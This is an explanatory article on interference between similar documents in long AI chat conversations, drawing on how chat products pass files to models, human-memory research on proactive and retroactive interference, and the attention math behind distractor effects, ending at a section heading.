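# Interference between documents in long AI conversations

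## How files and messages add up in a long conversation

Interference between documents occurs when a conversation contains several similar texts and an AI language model answers a question about one with something from another. People give assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini many files in one conversation, and a figure from the wrong file looks just as plausible as the right one. Psychologists use "interference" for a similar failure of human memory, in which learning one thing makes it harder to remember another. A competing explanation for the models' errors is that accuracy falls simply because there is too much text, regardless of how similar the documents are. If so, shortening the files should help whatever they contain, but that may not be enough if similarity is the cause, because a few similar files could cause errors even in a short conversation.

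Suppose a buyer uploads three supplier contracts to a chat assistant, one after another, and asks for the notice period of each after uploading it. The notice periods are 30, 60 and 90 days, in that order. The assistant gets the first two right but answers "60 days" for the third.

The number 60 came from the conversation, where it already appears twice, once in the second contract and once in the assistant's reply about that contract. That doesn't explain why the model gave it, and the first thing to find out is whether the third contract was in the model's context at all.

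### What the model receives at each turn

A language model keeps nothing from one turn of a chat to the next. OpenAI's developer guide to conversation state describes each request as "independent and stateless", so to continue a conversation, the application sends the earlier messages again with the new one. The model's *context* is everything it receives at a turn, including the provider's instructions, the files, the user's earlier messages and the model's earlier replies. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a documentation page for developers, also counts images, tool definitions and tool results.

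Models read text in *tokens*, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Suppose each contract is 8,000 tokens long, each question 30 and each answer 50. At the first turn, the model receives 8,030 tokens. At the second, it receives those again plus its first answer, the second contract and the second question, for a total of 16,110. At the third, the total is 24,190, and about two-thirds of that has nothing to do with the third contract. If the user then asked a fourth question without adding a file, the model would still receive all three contracts again. Developers can let OpenAI store the history on its servers so that they don't have to resend it, but OpenAI still charges for all the earlier input at every turn.

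The *context window* is the most text a model can take in at once. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's current flagship, it is one million tokens, so the three contracts would fill about 2.4 percent of it. Running out of room therefore seems unlikely to explain "60 days" on that model. However, the user reaches the model through a chat product, which may pass on much less than the user uploaded.

### Files that never reach the model

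A product can insert a whole file, insert excerpts found by a search, replace the file with a summary, or drop it. OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise* gives unusually exact figures for the first two, though they are for older models with 128,000-token windows, and OpenAI warns that they may change. If the uploaded documents total less than 110,000 tokens, ChatGPT Enterprise puts their full text into the context. Above that, it divides 55,000 tokens evenly among the files, divides another 55,000 in proportion to how much of each file remains, and leaves the rest in a search index. When the user asks a question, a search of the index supplies the excerpts that seem relevant.

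Given three contracts of 20,000, 60,000 and 100,000 tokens, this rule would include about 95 percent of the first, 61 percent of the second and 54 percent of the third in the context. For a single oversized file, OpenAI takes the text from the beginning. If it does the same with several files, a termination clause late in the third contract would reach the model only if the search found it.

Search is weakest when documents look alike. In *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025) studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search supplies a model with excerpts. They cut legal documents into pieces of about 500 characters, ran searches, and measured the share of retrieved pieces that did not come from the document containing the answer. That share was over 95 percent for non-disclosure agreements, in a pool of 362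 documents. Such agreements can be almost identical in structure and differ in little besides party names and dates.

The measure probably overstates the problem. A search that returns ten excerpts, one from the right contract and nine from others, scores 90 percent mismatch although the model has what it needs. Still, mismatches fell sharply when Reuter and colleagues put a summary of the whole document, about 150 characters long, in front of every excerpt. This suggests that the excerpts had lost the information about which contract they belonged to.

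If the search returns the notice clause of the second contract and misses that of the third, a model that reads its context perfectly may well answer "60 days". From the outside, the buyer can't distinguish this error from interference inside the model. The similar texts competed in the search engine, so a better model would not have fixed the error.

Claude also summarizes earlier messages when a conversation nears the context limit, provided the user has code execution switched on, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*. The summary replaces those messages in the context, and Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* warns that this may drop details. Agents, which are models that carry out long tasks in many steps, rely heavily on such summaries and on notes to themselves. Chat interfaces can also discard the oldest text first.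 The third contract is the newest file, so it would be discarded last, and this would cause wrong answers about the first contract long before it caused any about the third.

Users mostly can't see this happening, and their complaints about Google's Gemini app differ on when it starts to lose content. For the Gemini 3.1 generation of models, Google listed a window of 32,000 tokens for people without a paid plan, 128,000 on its Plus plan and one million on the Pro and Ultra plans. Google's *Upload & analyze files in Gemini Apps* warns that answers can miss some of the content when it exceeds the window. In June 2026, Android Authority's *Users say Gemini starts forgetting long before it's supposed to* quoted a user on X who put the app's working limit at about 16,000 tokens, or 25 to 30 messages. The buyer's three contracts would already exceed that limit. A post on Google's developer forum,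 *1M Token Context?*, puts the loss at 150,000 to 200,000 tokens. The post also reports that in AI Studio, Google's interface for developers, the model could still quote the opening messages after more than 500,000 tokens.

These are anecdotes, and the two estimates differ by a factor of about ten. Google had not replied when Android Authority published. The comparison with AI Studio is more informative. If a model recalls the start of a conversation through one interface but not through another, the most likely cause is the text that the app passes to the model, rather than the model's ability to use it.

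Text outside the context cannot interfere with anything inside the model. So blaming the second contract for the answer "60 days" requires first establishing that both contracts, or at least both notice clauses, were in the context when the model answered. Researchers know what was in the context because they write all of it themselves and send it directly to the model. Ordinary users of a chat app usually can't check.

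### How much of a conversation is similar text

Real conversations seem to accumulate overlapping documents, which can interfere with one another. In *ContextPilot*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for text that systems process more than once, so that they could make models respond faster. In MT-RAG, a collection of conversations in which a search supplies documents at each turn, they found that an average of 40 percent of the documents retrieved in a turn overlapped with earlier ones in the same session. This happens because users return to related topics, and the search retrieves the same documents again.

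This figure measures repetition, not conflict. A second copy of the third contract would state the same 90 days and might even help. But the figure does show that the older material in such a conversation is often about the same subject as the newer material, unlike the random padding in many laboratory tests. Jiang and colleagues note that distinct documents often share passages when they come from common templates, as in contract analysis, financial filings and code repositories. Two contracts from one template may be identical except for the number the buyer needs.

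### Interference, capacity and the kinds of error

*Interference* is a loss of accuracy caused by other material that resembles or contradicts the material asked for. In *proactive interference*, earlier material disrupts the use of later material, as when the second contract causes an error in an answer about the third. In *retroactive interference*, later material disrupts the use of earlier material, as when the buyer asks about the first contract again and the answer gives the 90 days from the third.

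Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, brought the first of these terms from psychology to language models. They illustrate it with a patient's blood pressure, which reads 120 on arrival, 128 ten minutes later and 125 at discharge. A model asked for the latest reading should answer 125, but the two older readings may lead it to answer wrongly. Wang and Sun also distinguish between the difficulty of finding a passage in a large amount of text and the difficulty of telling it apart from similar ones. A new blood-pressure reading replaces the old one, whereas in the contract case all three notice periods remain in force. The model therefore has to keep track of which value belongs to which document, and knowing which came last is enough only if the question is about the last one.

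A *capacity limit* is a loss of accuracy caused by the amount of material, whatever its content. It differs from the context window, which is the maximum amount of text the model can take in, because it affects text that is already inside the window. Anthropic tells developers that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows, and calls this "context rot". A capacity limit could explain this, but so could interference, because a longer conversation usually contains more passages that resemble one another.

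To separate the two, experimenters control what surrounds the *evidence*, the passage that contains the correct answer (here, the notice clause of the third contract). *Neutral filler* is added text that is unrelated to the question and doesn't resemble the evidence, such as a chapter from a novel. A *distractor* resembles the evidence but doesn't answer the question, like the notice clause of the second contract. A *rival value* is a different answer to the same question elsewhere in the context. For example, an email in the chat might give the third contract's notice period as 45 days. The distinction between distractors and rival values depends on how the question is worded. If the buyer asks only "what is the notice period?", then 30 and 60 become rival values, since nothing in the question rules them out.

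An *intrusion* is a wrong answer that the model copied from elsewhere in the context rather than made up. "60 days" looks like an intrusion, while "120 days" would look made up. But contracts commonly have notice periods of 30, 60 or 90 days, so a model that had lost track of all three files might guess 60 from general knowledge. If the periods were 37, 61 and 94 days, an answer of 61 would be much harder to explain as a guess.

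*Faithful use* means answering from the document the user asked about, and from nothing that contradicts it. This is stricter than being correct. If the second and third contracts both had a notice period of 60 days, a model could read the wrong one and still give the correct figure. Reuter and colleagues point out that lawyers would not accept this, because they need to trace an answer to a clause in the right document.

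### Four explanations for "60 days"

Apart from missing text, a capacity limit or interference, the buyer's question may have been unclear. "The third contract" could mean the third one uploaded, the third one signed, or a file named "Contract 3". *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), which tests how well models edit files, reports this kind of ambiguity in tasks with added irrelevant documents. Its checks distinguished content so similar that a model might mix it in from instructions that could apply to the wrong files, such as "merge all CSV files". One repair was to rewrite the instruction to give exact filenames.

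The four explanations predict different results for the contract example. The table shows what each one predicts when taken alone. The column on similar text shows its predicted effect compared with neutral filler of the same length.

| Explanation | Adding neutral filler | Similar text at equal length | Kind of wrong answer | Removing the earlier files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text missing from the context | No effect until the product starts to cut text, then a sudden loss | No difference if files go in whole; worse if a search picks excerpts | "Not found", a made-up figure, or a figure from whichever contract did get in | Helps if it makes room for the third contract or keeps the search off the wrong one |
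| Too much text (capacity limit) | Accuracy falls as the filler grows | No worse than filler | Omissions and made-up figures, with no special pull toward 30 or 60 | Helps, but not if filler of the same length takes their place |
| Interference | Little or no effect | Accuracy falls | Intrusions: 30 or 60 | Helps, even if filler takes their place |
| Question left open by the text | No effect | Accuracy falls if the added text offers further possible answers | A figure that is right for another contract, or a request to clarify | Helps, because only one reading is left |

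A user would naturally try removing the earlier files, but this is the least informative of the four tests because every explanation predicts that it can help. Removing two contracts shortens the context and also removes the competing clauses. To tell which change improved the result, an experimenter has to replace the contracts with neutral filler.

The test is also hard to carry out within a chat. OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT* notes that content from a file can remain in the conversation after the user deletes the saved copy. Even if the contract were gone, the assistant's earlier reply of "60 days" would still be there. *Mutable Transcripts* (2026), which proposes chats whose earlier turns users can edit, argues that existing systems give users no direct way to remove old material like this. It is safer to run the test in a new conversation that contains only the third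 contract.

The filler column better distinguishes a capacity limit from interference, and recent experiments have made that comparison. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) reports that accuracy on a retrieval task stayed between 0.96 and 0.99 with about 32,000 tokens of neutral filler in view, more text than the buyer's three contracts combined. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) held the length fixed and varied the content of the added text. Of the kinds they tried, records in the same format as the evidence caused the largest drop. Both results suggest interference, at least for looking up a single fact. They don't rule out an effect of length, since the first paper also reports that padding with blank space substantially hurt a small model's performance on exam questions.

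Interference and an unclear question are the hardest pair of causes to tell apart, because both produce answers of 30 or 60 days and both get worse as more similar contracts are added. The obvious check is to ask again with the supplier's name and the exact filename. If the answer is still 60 days, ambiguity is an unlikely cause. If it changes to 90, either could still be the cause, because the exact name removes the ambiguity but also gives the model a better cue for finding the right clause, which could reduce interference.

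## What experiments on human memory found

Someone who has learned several lists of words may fail to recall one of them because of how much they learned or because the lists are similar. Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1890s. The standard way to separate the two causes is the AB-AC design, which keeps the amount of learning the same and varies whether the lists share cues.

### Two partners for one cue

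Each letter stands for a word. People first learn A-B pairs such as *house–rent*, where *house* is the cue and *rent* is its partner. Then they learn A-C pairs with the same cue and a new partner, such as *house–lease*. In the control condition, the other list uses a different cue. The table extends an example from *Buildup and release from proactive interference* (Kliegl and Bäuml, 2021), which reviews the research on this design and two others.

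| Condition | First list | Second list | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive interference | house–rent | house–lease | Second partner of *house*? | lease |
| Its control | earth–round | house–lease | Partner of *house*? | lease |
| Retroactive interference | house–rent | house–lease | First partner of *house*? | rent |
| Its control | house–rent | table–cook | Partner of *house*? | rent |

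Each kind of interference is the gap in recall between a condition and its control. If people recalled *lease* 80 percent of the time after learning *earth–round*, but only 60 percent of the time after *house–rent*, the proactive interference would be 20 percentage points. People learn the same number of pairs either way, so a limit on how much they can learn would lower both scores equally, and the gap must come from the shared cue. The three supplier contracts similarly pair one cue, "notice period", with 30, 60 and 90 days.

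The shared cue may hurt recall because *rent* comes to mind and blocks *lease*. In line with this, Kliegl and Bäuml report that extra study of the first list lowers recall of the second, and extra study of the second raises it. Another possible explanation is that people remember both words but can't tell which list each came from. This would explain why the first list interferes less with the second when people learn the first over four days instead of one, or when three days separate the lists. Both explanations may be right.

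A shared cue can also help. In an experiment by Wahlheim and Jacoby (2013), people studying the second list had to point out any cue whose partner had changed. At the test, they recalled the new partner better than control pairs if they still remembered the change, but worse if they had noticed the change and then forgotten it. Unlike three separate contracts, a contract amendment that quotes the clause it replaces puts this kind of link in writing.

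### Earlier lists and changes of category

In the first half of the twentieth century, psychologists mostly blamed forgetting on what people learn afterward. If volunteers forgot much of a laboratory list within a week, psychologists blamed whatever the volunteers had learned outside the laboratory that week. Underwood (1957) instead blamed the lists that the volunteers had learned earlier, often in the same laboratory. Comparing published studies, Underwood found that people forgot about a quarter of a list within a day if it was their first, and about three-quarters if they had already learned many others.

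The effect is very large, but each earlier list increased both the amount of material and the resemblance, so the comparison can't rule out a capacity limit.

Keppel and Underwood (1962) found the same effect within minutes. They used a task in which people see three letters, count backward by threes to prevent rehearsal, and then try to recall the letters. Peterson and Peterson (1959) had reported that recall on this task fell sharply within 18 seconds. They took this as evidence that memories fade by themselves, since numbers seemed too unlike letters to interfere with them. Keppel and Underwood examined each trial separately and found that, as the delay grew, recall leveled off at 99 percent on the first trial and 58 percent on the third. If the letters simply faded, they should have faded on the first trial too. Berman, Jonides and Lewis (2009) add that counting backward requires people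 to hold numbers in memory, so the counting itself may interfere.

A capacity limit could still explain the decline, because by the third trial people have seen more letters. Wickens, Born and Allen (1963) tested this by changing the type of material. On each trial, people saw a string of three consonants or three digits, then did a 10-second distractor task before recalling it. Recall fell over successive trials with the same type of string. When the type changed, recall rose to nearly the level of the first trial, according to Malmberg, Criss and colleagues (2012). People had seen more material by then, so recall should have dropped further if a limit on the total were the cause. Psychologists call this recovery "release from proactive interference".

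Recall may not recover after every kind of change. Hubbard, Weaver and colleagues, in *Reexamination of "Release-From-Pi" Phenomena*, found that recall accuracy did not recover when words with a new kind of meaning followed a series of words with similar meanings. This conflicts with earlier reports of recovery after such changes. However, a change in meaning is less drastic than a change from consonants to digits, where anyone trying to recall digits can dismiss every letter that comes to mind.

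A change can also improve recall if people learn of it only at the test. Gardiner, Craik and Birtwistle (1972) switched from garden flowers to wild flowers, and most people didn't notice. Recall improved among people told about the switch just before they answered. They must have stored the wild flowers well enough, and the better cue helped with retrieval.

Malmberg and colleagues studied another source of interference, the test itself. In some recognition tests, accuracy falls as people answer more questions, even though studying more words does not reduce it. Accuracy fell least when the questions about each category came in one large block. The assistant's reply about the second contract could likewise add a competing "60 days" to the conversation.

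### More facts about one cue

In *fan effect* experiments, people memorize made-up facts of the form "a person is in a location", such as "the lawyer is in the park". Each person and each location appears in one to three facts, as Anderson (1983) describes. The fan of a cue, here a person or location, is the number of facts it appears in. People then see sentences and decide as fast as they can whether they learned each one. In Anderson's original experiment, published in 1974, participants took 1.11 seconds on average to recognize a fact whose person and location appeared in no other fact, and 1.36 seconds when each appeared in three.

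Anderson's explanation is that a cue sends out a limited amount of activation, which is divided among all the facts attached to the cue. On this account, related facts interfere with each other because they compete for that limited supply, so "interference" and "limited capacity" are not always rival explanations.

Later experiments found that the slowdown disappears when people can combine the facts into one situation, such as several objects in the same room. It also seems not to affect facts that people have practiced far beyond the point of learning. These experiments measure speed because everyone has memorized the facts before the test. For a model, the natural measure is accuracy, so a drop in correct answers would be only a loose analogue of Anderson's result.

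### Which direction is stronger in people

In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) tested language models for interference in both directions. They contrast the results with the common claim that, in humans, later learning damages earlier learning more than the reverse. They note in their background section that this depends on the experiment's design, and the human evidence supports that qualification.

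Which kind of interference is larger depends mostly on the delay before the test. Right after the second list, its words are fresh and people can easily tell them from older ones. Kliegl and Bäuml note that proactive interference is often absent at this point and appears only after a longer interval. Retroactive interference is already large by then. Underwood argued for the importance of earlier learning, but he accepted that a list learned in between could cause heavy forgetting within minutes. A 1948 experiment that compared the two kinds found that retroactive interference was larger after 5 hours, but that they were about equal after 48 hours.

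Proactive interference grows with the number of earlier lists and usually with how well people learned them. How well people learn the later lists seems to affect retroactive interference less than psychologists once thought. When experimenters varied how long people studied the later lists, without giving them extra practice at recall, well-learned lists caused no more retroactive interference than poorly learned ones.

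Similarity contributes to both proactive and retroactive interference, so it doesn't simply favor one over the other. Chattaraj and Raj suggest that a change of category can shift the balance toward proactive interference, but Wickens and colleagues found that such a change removed most proactive interference.

When people learn two lists and take a test immediately, retroactive interference is stronger than proactive interference, but this isn't a general law of human memory. The immediate test is probably the fairest comparison with a model, because a model answers straight after receiving its context. However, the model may have received hundreds of earlier values, while the people learned only one earlier list.

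Retroactive interference also doesn't always produce wrong answers from the newer material. The encyclopedia article *Interference and Forgetting* describes a study by Melton and Irwin (1940) in which people learned two similar lists and then relearned the first. As practice on the second list increased, wrong answers from that list became more common and then rarer, but the first list remained hard to recall. Melton and Irwin concluded that new learning also weakens the old associations. An answer copied from another document therefore points to interference, but a missing answer may also result from it.

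### Replacing old information, and forgetting on request

In some tasks, each new value makes the last one obsolete, as with the blood-pressure readings. Oberauer and Vockenberg (2009), in *Updating of working memory*, studied such replacements by having people remember several letters or patterns, each in its own position on the screen, and replace them with new ones up to 20 times in a trial.

Old items left traces in memory, as people updated a position faster when a letter they had already replaced returned to its former place than when it appeared somewhere else. Yet with one exception, people did not get slower at updating or worse at recalling the final items as replacements accumulated. Wang and Sun, who gave models a similar task, describe this as a plateau, meaning that beyond a certain point, more old values do people little additional harm. They attribute it to people's ability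 to detach outdated items from their places before storing new ones.

That explanation needs qualifying, because people evidently don't detach old items completely. Oberauer and Vockenberg refer to "Lingering bindings" in their paper's title. The experiments also stopped at 20 replacements, so they don't show that human recall would hold up after several hundred.

The evidence that people can remove items deliberately is better. *Removal of Information from Working Memory* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Oberauer, 2013) introduced a method for separating removal from the other parts of updating. In such experiments, a signal shows which item is about to change, and people can start removing it before its replacement appears.

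However, updating can cause errors. *Control of interference during working memory updating* (Szmalec, Verbruggen and colleagues, 2011) used the n-back task, in which people watch a stream of items and say whether each matches the one a fixed number of steps earlier. Constant updating kept people from firmly linking the items to their places in the sequence, so an old item could feel familiar enough to be mistaken for the right one. Whether people reach a plateau may therefore depend on how much time the task gives them to link items to places.

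People can also drop information when someone tells them to. Festini and Reuter-Lorenz (2014), in *Cognitive control of familiarity*, found that an instruction to forget reduces proactive interference in working memory. These experiments present a word that was in the previous list but isn't in the current one. People have trouble rejecting the word because it seems familiar, but they have less trouble if they were told to forget it. In a later experiment with 43 young adults, words that people had read with no instruction to remember or forget caused about as much interference as words they had to remember, so the instruction to forget itself seems to reduce the interference.

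A cue to forget doesn't erase anything. In older experiments, a cue to forget the first half of a 12-word sequence made the second half easier to recall, but people could still recognize the "forgotten" words as often as the others. A cue to forget the second of two letter strings did not improve recall of the first. Part of the benefit may come from rehearsal, because people who can stop repeating some words have more time to repeat the rest. A model that reads its whole context at once has no obvious equivalent of rehearsal, so it could fail to benefit from a cue to forget for reasons that have little to do with interference.

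### Decay, a shared resource or interference

*Working memory* is what a person can keep available for immediate use, such as a phone number while dialing it. It holds very little, and psychologists disagree about why. In *What Limits Working Memory Capacity?*, Oberauer, Farrell and colleagues (2016) compared how well three explanations fit the same findings.

According to the *decay* account, memories fade within seconds unless people refresh them, and a large set fades faster than anyone can refresh it. The account explains well why people remember less when a second task keeps them busier. In one experiment, people had to remember letters while making judgments about digits. They remembered fewer letters when they had to make eight judgments between two letters than when they had to make four in the same total time. Decay theorists argue that eight judgments left less free time for refreshing.

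People can hold a list of letters for 10 seconds or more without further loss, even while a task blocks both silent repetition and attention. The limit on how much people can hold also appears without any delay. Tsubomi and colleagues (2013) showed people colored squares and estimated the same capacity whether the test came immediately or after one second. Oberauer and colleagues conclude that decay can't explain the limit for verbal material, though they leave open whether visual memories fade. Wixted (2004), writing about forgetting in general, notes that psychologists once almost universally rejected decay but now consider it a possible contributor again.

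On the *resource* account, memories and mental tasks share a limited supply of something, so each gets less as their number grows. The main evidence for this account is that unrelated material impairs memory. Oberauer and Kliegl (2006) had people keep track of either two digits or two digits and two positions in a grid. People were less accurate when they also had to track the positions, although positions have little in common with digits. This is similar to how neutral filler can lower a model's accuracy.

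In the same experiment, though, adding two digits impaired memory more than adding two positions. The difference also appears with more similar categories. People recall a list of letters followed by digits better than an equally long list of letters alone. A resource theorist could propose separate supplies of the resource for letters and digits, but would then need another supply for every category that shows the same effect.

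The *interference* account needs no such additions, because it holds that memories get confused with one another or distort one another. How much fits in memory therefore depends on what else is there. Its most striking support comes from an experiment in which people remembered letters while reading words aloud. Reading one word after each letter lowered recall. Saying the same word four times did not lower it further, but reading three different words did. Repeating a word also took time and effort, so neither decay nor a shared resource easily explains why only different words lowered recall further.

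This account has more trouble explaining the effect of a busy schedule. Its defenders suggest that people use free time to clear distractors from memory. They don't yet have a good explanation for why digits and positions interfere with each other at all.

Of the three explanations, Oberauer and colleagues think interference fits the findings best. They consider two theories worth pursuing, one based on interference alone and one that adds a small general resource, which may hold only one item. Oberauer later reported in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings* that longer word lists mainly led people to confuse words within the list, and very rarely to choose words from outside it. This suggests that people lose track of which word goes where rather than forgetting the words. Cowan (2022) reanalyzed the data in *Item-Position Binding Capacity Limits and Word Limits in Working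 Memory* and argued that memory for the words themselves is also limited.

This is essentially the same dispute as the one about models. A capacity limit in a model corresponds to the resource account, since it predicts that any added text will do harm. Decay has no close counterpart, because earlier messages don't fade between turns. The human findings make a mixed answer plausible for models, in which similarity has a strong effect and the amount of text has a smaller one, but they can't settle how a model works.

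If researchers judge two texts to be similar only because the texts interfere with each other, similarity can't explain the interference. Oberauer and colleagues therefore want measures of similarity that don't depend on memory performance. Researchers testing models should likewise decide which texts count as similar before they look at the errors.

### Signs to look for in a model

The human experiments suggest six things to check, here applied to the contracts.

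1. Similarity should matter at equal length. The kind of error may reveal more than the number. When experimenters made distractors more similar to the items people had to remember, people recalled more items correctly, but their remaining errors were more often confusions with the distractor.
2. Wrong answers should often be intrusions.
3. Accuracy should recover when the category changes. After ten contracts and ten questions about notice periods, a question about the author of a newly added article should be easy, even though the context is now longer than before. A pure capacity limit predicts the opposite. The experimenter has to check that the new question isn't simply easier, by also asking it in an empty conversation.
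4. Accuracy should fall as more values share a cue. Ten different notice periods should cause more errors than two in a context of the same length.
5. There may be a plateau, where further outdated values stop doing additional harm.
6. An instruction to disregard the earlier contracts may improve the answer about the latest one.

The last two are signs that a system can control interference, as people partly can. If a model shows neither, that could mean interference affects it more than it affects people, so it isn't evidence against interference.

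## How attention makes texts compete

Anderson explained the fan effect by proposing that related facts share a limited supply of activation. Language models also divide a limited supply, called attention, using an exact formula. Under that formula, both similar text and sheer length can draw attention away from the evidence, but a single similar passage can draw away as much as thousands of unrelated tokens.

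### How a model divides its attention

A model represents each token as a long list of numbers that many layers revise in turn. Attention is the step in which a token takes in information from earlier tokens. Each layer has several attention *heads*, which do this in parallel. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) briefly describes the calculation, which goes as follows for the buyer's contracts.

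Suppose the model is about to write the notice period of the third contract. The latest token produces a *query*, a list of numbers that acts like a description of what to look for. Every earlier token has a *key*, which acts like a label, and a second list that holds the content it can pass on. (Engineers call this second list the "value", which is different from a rival value such as 45 days.) The head multiplies the query and each key number by number, then adds up the products to get that token's score. A better match gives a higher score. The softmax function then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and the head blends the contents in those proportions.

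If s* is the score of the evidence and s_j the score of any other token, the attention share of the evidence is:

`exp(s*) / (exp(s*) + sum of exp(s_j) over all other tokens)`

Here exp(s) means 2.718 to the power of s, so each extra point of score multiplies a token's weight by about 2.7.

Suppose the third contract's notice clause is a single token with a score of 10, and 1,000 unrelated tokens each score 0. The clause then has a weight of about 22,000 against 1,000 for the filler, so its share is 0.96. If the context also contains the second contract's notice clause, which has the same wording but the wrong supplier and scores 9.5, that share drops to 0.61. The near-copy weighs as much as about 13,000 filler tokens, which is more than a whole contract.

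| Filler tokens | No near-copy | One near-copy | Three near-copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| 100,000 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

The same formula produces both interference and length effects. The change across the top row comes from interference, since the length hardly varies, and the change down the first column comes from length, since no other text resembles the evidence.

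Near-copies seem almost harmless in the bottom row only because the filler has already taken most of the attention. The right clause still gets only about 1.6 times the weight of a near-copy, however much filler there is. Filler with no consistent content weakens the signal from the evidence, while a near-copy adds a signal for a specific wrong answer. This fits the earlier expectation that too much text leads to omissions and made-up figures, and that interference leads to intrusions.

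Repetition can give a wrong answer more attention than the right clause, even if the right clause has the highest score. The buyer's conversation already contains "60 days" twice. If both mentions score 9.5 and there are 1,000 filler tokens, the right clause gets 44 percent of the attention, while the two mentions together get 54 percent.

These numbers describe one head in one layer, with scores fixed in advance. A real model has many heads, and later layers can correct earlier errors. Scores also depend on the surrounding text, because by the later layers a clause's key may include the supplier's name. So an attention share isn't the probability of a correct answer. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* measured shares in small models and found that losses grew faster than a single head's share would imply.

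### Why attention spreads out in long texts

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved early results about what attention cannot compute. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, restate Hahn's result that changing one input symbol changes a model's output by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the input length. If the answer depends on one symbol, the model becomes less and less confident as the input grows.

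Veličković and colleagues proved a similar result for the shares themselves. A head's spread is the gap between its highest and lowest scores. No token can have more than exp(spread) times the weight of the lowest-scoring one, so in a text of n tokens, no share can exceed exp(spread)/n. If the spread stays the same, doubling the text halves this ceiling. They also showed that the spread can't grow indefinitely, because a model with a finite vocabulary and continuous layers can only produce scores within fixed limits. Every share must therefore approach zero as the text gets longer.

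The length at which the ceiling matters depends on the spread. Veličković and colleagues measured the spread in two Gemma models, small open models from Google, on about 4,000 tokens of code. The average was 5.69 in the smaller model and 5.82 in the larger, so the contract example, with a spread of 10, assumes an unusually sharp head. A head with a spread of 5.69 could give one token a share of at most 0.23 among 1,000 others. But the sharpest head in the smaller model had a spread of 14.78, enough for a share of 0.96 among 100,000 others. The maximum in the larger model was 32.74, and at that spread the ceiling has no practical effect within any existing context window. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that a model will fail at a length people use.

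They also trained a small model with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It was right 98.6 percent of the time with 16 items, 53.8 percent with 1,024 and 12.4 percent with 16,384. The head's attention spread out as the sets grew. However, larger random sets also tend to contain more items close to the maximum, so the test increases both length and similarity. Sharpening the attention raised accuracy at 1,024 items only to 57.7 percent. This may be because a wrong item often had the highest score, in which case sharpening would give that item even more attention.

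Chiang and Cholak studied an even simpler task, deciding whether a string of zeros and ones starts with a one. They built a model by hand in which the first symbol's share of attention follows the formula above, with every other symbol at score 0. The model was right on every string they tried, up to 1,000 symbols, although its confidence fell toward 50 percent. It stayed accurate because the other symbols passed on no content, so they diluted the signal but could not reverse it.

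In a second version, the other symbols did pass on their content. This model can go wrong once their combined weight reaches that of the first symbol, which happens when the first symbol's score is no higher than log(n − 1), using the natural logarithm. For a score of 10, that takes about 22,000 other symbols. Even then, whether the answer is wrong depends on what those symbols are, so length causes errors here through content that favors a wrong answer.

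Their remedy was to multiply all scores by log n. With this change, models trained on strings of only 10 symbols handled strings of 1,000 perfectly, while models without it did little better than guessing. The change also slightly improved machine translation when the training sentences were short and the test sentences were long.

In the contract example, this remedy would help much more against filler than against near-copies, because multiplying all the scores widens large gaps more than small ones. Suppose the scores of 10 for the evidence, 9.5 for a near-copy and 0 for filler suit a text of 1,000 tokens. For 100,000 tokens, the rule multiplies them by 5/3, which raises the first two to 16.7 and 15.8 and leaves filler at 0. The evidence's share of attention among 100,000 filler tokens then rises from 0.18 to 0.99, but with one near-copy added, it reaches only 0.69.

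### More distractors, stronger distractors

So far we have assumed that the near-copies have a fixed score. In practice, distractors match the question to varying degrees, and the more distractors there are, the closer the best match among them is likely to be. Ghaffari and colleagues formalized this as a theorem.

They assume that the scores of N distractors vary randomly, following a bell curve, and that the model must give the evidence some minimum share of its attention to do better than a base accuracy a, such as that of guessing. Let p be the probability that a single distractor scores too low to push the evidence below that minimum. Then accuracy can't exceed a + (1 − a) × p^N. If the evidence scores three standard deviations above the average distractor and the minimum share is half, p is 0.99865. The chance that no single distractor takes too much attention is then about 87 percent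 with 100 distractors and 26 percent with 1,000.

To keep accuracy steady with N distractors, the evidence needs a lead over the average distractor that grows like the square root of 2 log N, measured in standard deviations. The required lead is about 3.0 for 100 distractors and 4.3 for 10,000. It grows slowly, but any fixed lead eventually becomes too small as more distractors are added.

Meeting this requirement doesn't guarantee success, because the bound ignores the combined weight of all distractors except the strongest. *Sessa* (2026), a paper about an attention architecture, includes a lemma showing that the evidence keeps a share of at least 1 − δ among n tokens if it scores at least log((n − 1)/δ) above its closest competitor. For a share of 0.96 among 1,000 other tokens, a lead of about 10.1 is enough.

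N in the theorem counts only effective distractors, those with a realistic chance of scoring close to the evidence. Ten contracts from one template might add ten to N, while a novel pasted into the chat might add almost none, so the theorem is about interference rather than length. To test it, researchers have to identify the effective distractors before looking at the errors, just as they have to judge similarity beforehand in studies of human memory.

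Ghaffari and colleagues checked the assumptions in two small open models, using the logarithm of the attention that each distractor sentence received. These values didn't follow a bell curve. The strongest distractor was still within 7 percent of the predicted level in Llama 3, but in Gemma 3 it reached 4.18 standard deviations at one of three lengths, instead of the predicted 2.80.

They also tested Gemma 3 on a secret code stated once among 50 other sentences. Accuracy was 100 percent with no decoys, 67 percent when one of those sentences stated a different code in the same words, and 33 percent when two did. Nothing in the question showed which code was the right one, so a model that picked at random among the codes would score 50 and 33 percent. With only 15 trials per condition, the lower scores may reflect an unanswerable question rather than severe interference. When the decoys had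 a different label, such as "backup code", accuracy stayed at 100 percent.

### How models tie a value to its name

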